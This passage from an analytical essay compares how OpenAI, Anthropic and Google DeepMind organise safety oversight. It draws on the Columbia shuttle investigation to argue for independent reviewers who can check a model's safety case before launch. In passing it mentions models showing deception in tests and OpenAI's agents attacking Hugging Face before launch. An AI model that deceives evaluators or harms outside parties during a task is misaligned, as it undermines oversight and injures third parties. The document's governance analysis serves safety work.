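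| Post or body | Who holds or leads it | Do they also lead research? | To whom they answer | Power over launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of safety | Saachi Jain | No, but her manager does | Mia Glaese, as far as is known | Advice |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan from October 2024; current holder not confirmed | Probably, judging by Kaplan's title | Not published; probably the chief executive | Approval, with the chief executive |
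| Google DeepMind, Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | No, judging by their titles | Not published; Ibrahim probably answers to the chief executive | Review and advice |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Probably has a research role | Not published | Recommendations |
| Google DeepMind, Launch Review forum | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Approval |

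Outside assessments don't settle which arrangement works best. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded the companies' safety practices, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores out of 4 of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. But these overall scores combine governance with technical risk assessment, transparency and other subjects, so Anthropic's lead could have little to do with its Responsible Scaling Officer. The index also came out in July, the same month as OpenAI's reorganisation, which was too early to judge the reorganisation's effects.

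Assessors for an earlier edition, in December 2025, found that eight leading companies, including all three in the table, lacked "independent oversight", among other things, according to The Independent. The institute campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, the finding suggests that neither Google DeepMind's councils nor Anthropic's officer had satisfied outside experts.

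### What the Columbia investigators recommended

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The Board had no confidence that other corrective actions would make shuttle flights safer without changes to management, and it expected people inside NASA to resist those changes.

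NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The Board instead found a "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left safety staff short of people, independence and authority. Safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. Managers did not always have to overrule them, because they had often failed to object. The main danger of putting OpenAI's evaluators under a research manager is also that they may not object, and a formal right to stop a run would not remove that danger.

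The investigators wanted a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, with complete control over technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, in remarks Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. They also wanted an independent safety organisation with "line authority over all levels of safety oversight", according to the executive summary that Spaceflight Now published. Safety staff at each level would then answer to safety managers rather than to the people responsible for flying on time.

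OpenAI sets some of its own safety margins. It writes the standard that a Critical model's safeguards must meet, and Altman or his designee can accept the remaining risk. Turcotte's principle implies that someone outside research should at least control the thresholds and any exceptions to them.

But the comparison with NASA only partly holds. The shuttle had written requirements for its parts, and a waiver recorded that a part did not meet them. Nobody can yet specify how much deception in a test is acceptable, as an engineer can specify the largest safe piece of foam. A technical authority at OpenAI would have to invent many of its requirements. To do that, it would need people who understand training well, many of whom already work in research.

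Models also change while staff are testing them. A fuel tank stays the same between inspections, but a model in training may learn to do something new. It can also cause harm before launch, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An authority that met only before launches would act too late to prevent such harm. It would have to approve the training stages as well, and might end up working so closely with the researchers that it lost some of its independence.

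NASA faced some of the same pressure as OpenAI, although NASA is a government agency and OpenAI has competitors and is preparing to sell shares. Warwick reported that safety at NASA lost out to cost and schedule, and that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

NASA's later record gives only modest support to separation. The agency created an independent engineering capacity, and a review group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it had to complete before flying again, according to btw.media. On the first flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank. NASA paused flights again and redesigned the tank. The new organizational structure did not stop NASA from launching with an uncertain risk, though it may have made the second pause easier to order.

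### Splitting the builders from the reviewers

OpenAI could leave the safety staff who build safeguards and improve training in the research organization, and have a smaller group outside it review their work. In the three lines model from risk management, the builders would belong to the first line and the reviewers to the second.

Under this arrangement, the builders might write a safety case for the model before a launch. The reviewers would look for the weakest claims in it and run their own tests on their own computing power, including some the builders had never seen. They would send their conclusions to Altman and the Safety and Security Committee at the same time. Glaese could add a reply but couldn't edit what they wrote. If the reviewers refused to approve the model, Altman could overrule them only in writing, and the committee would see his reasons before the launch.

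In the earlier calculation, this design lets through about one serious flaw in 20, because it combines the better value of *f* with the better value of *s*. That is probably too optimistic. Builders may take less care if they expect the reviewers to catch their mistakes, and reviewers who did not watch the training may miss things. If less careful building lowered *f* from 75% to 60%, the company would release two flaws instead of one. That would still be better than three, but the advantage would disappear if *s* also fell to about 62%.

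OpenAI already has parts of this design. The SAG reviews evidence, the committee can halt a release, and outside assessors examine some of the work. But the SAG consists of internal safety leaders, some of whom probably manage the work they judge, and the assessors can't delay anything. OpenAI does not appear to have a full-time group of reviewers outside Glaese's organisation.

The committee might be able to create one. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the company must lend the Foundation the employees it reasonably needs, so the committee could ask for five or six evaluators and some computing power. But those evaluators would expect to return to their old managers and might hesitate to embarrass them. To avoid this, the Foundation would have to set their pay and decide their promotions while they worked for it, or hire its own people.

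Hiring reviewers would be difficult because few people can judge a frontier model's training, and each one hired leaves one fewer person to build safeguards. Staff could rotate between reviewing and building safeguards to keep their knowledge current, but a reviewer who will work for Glaese next year has a reason to be lenient with her this year. One compromise would be to rotate staff under a permanent head of review, who would sign the conclusions and have no research job to return to.
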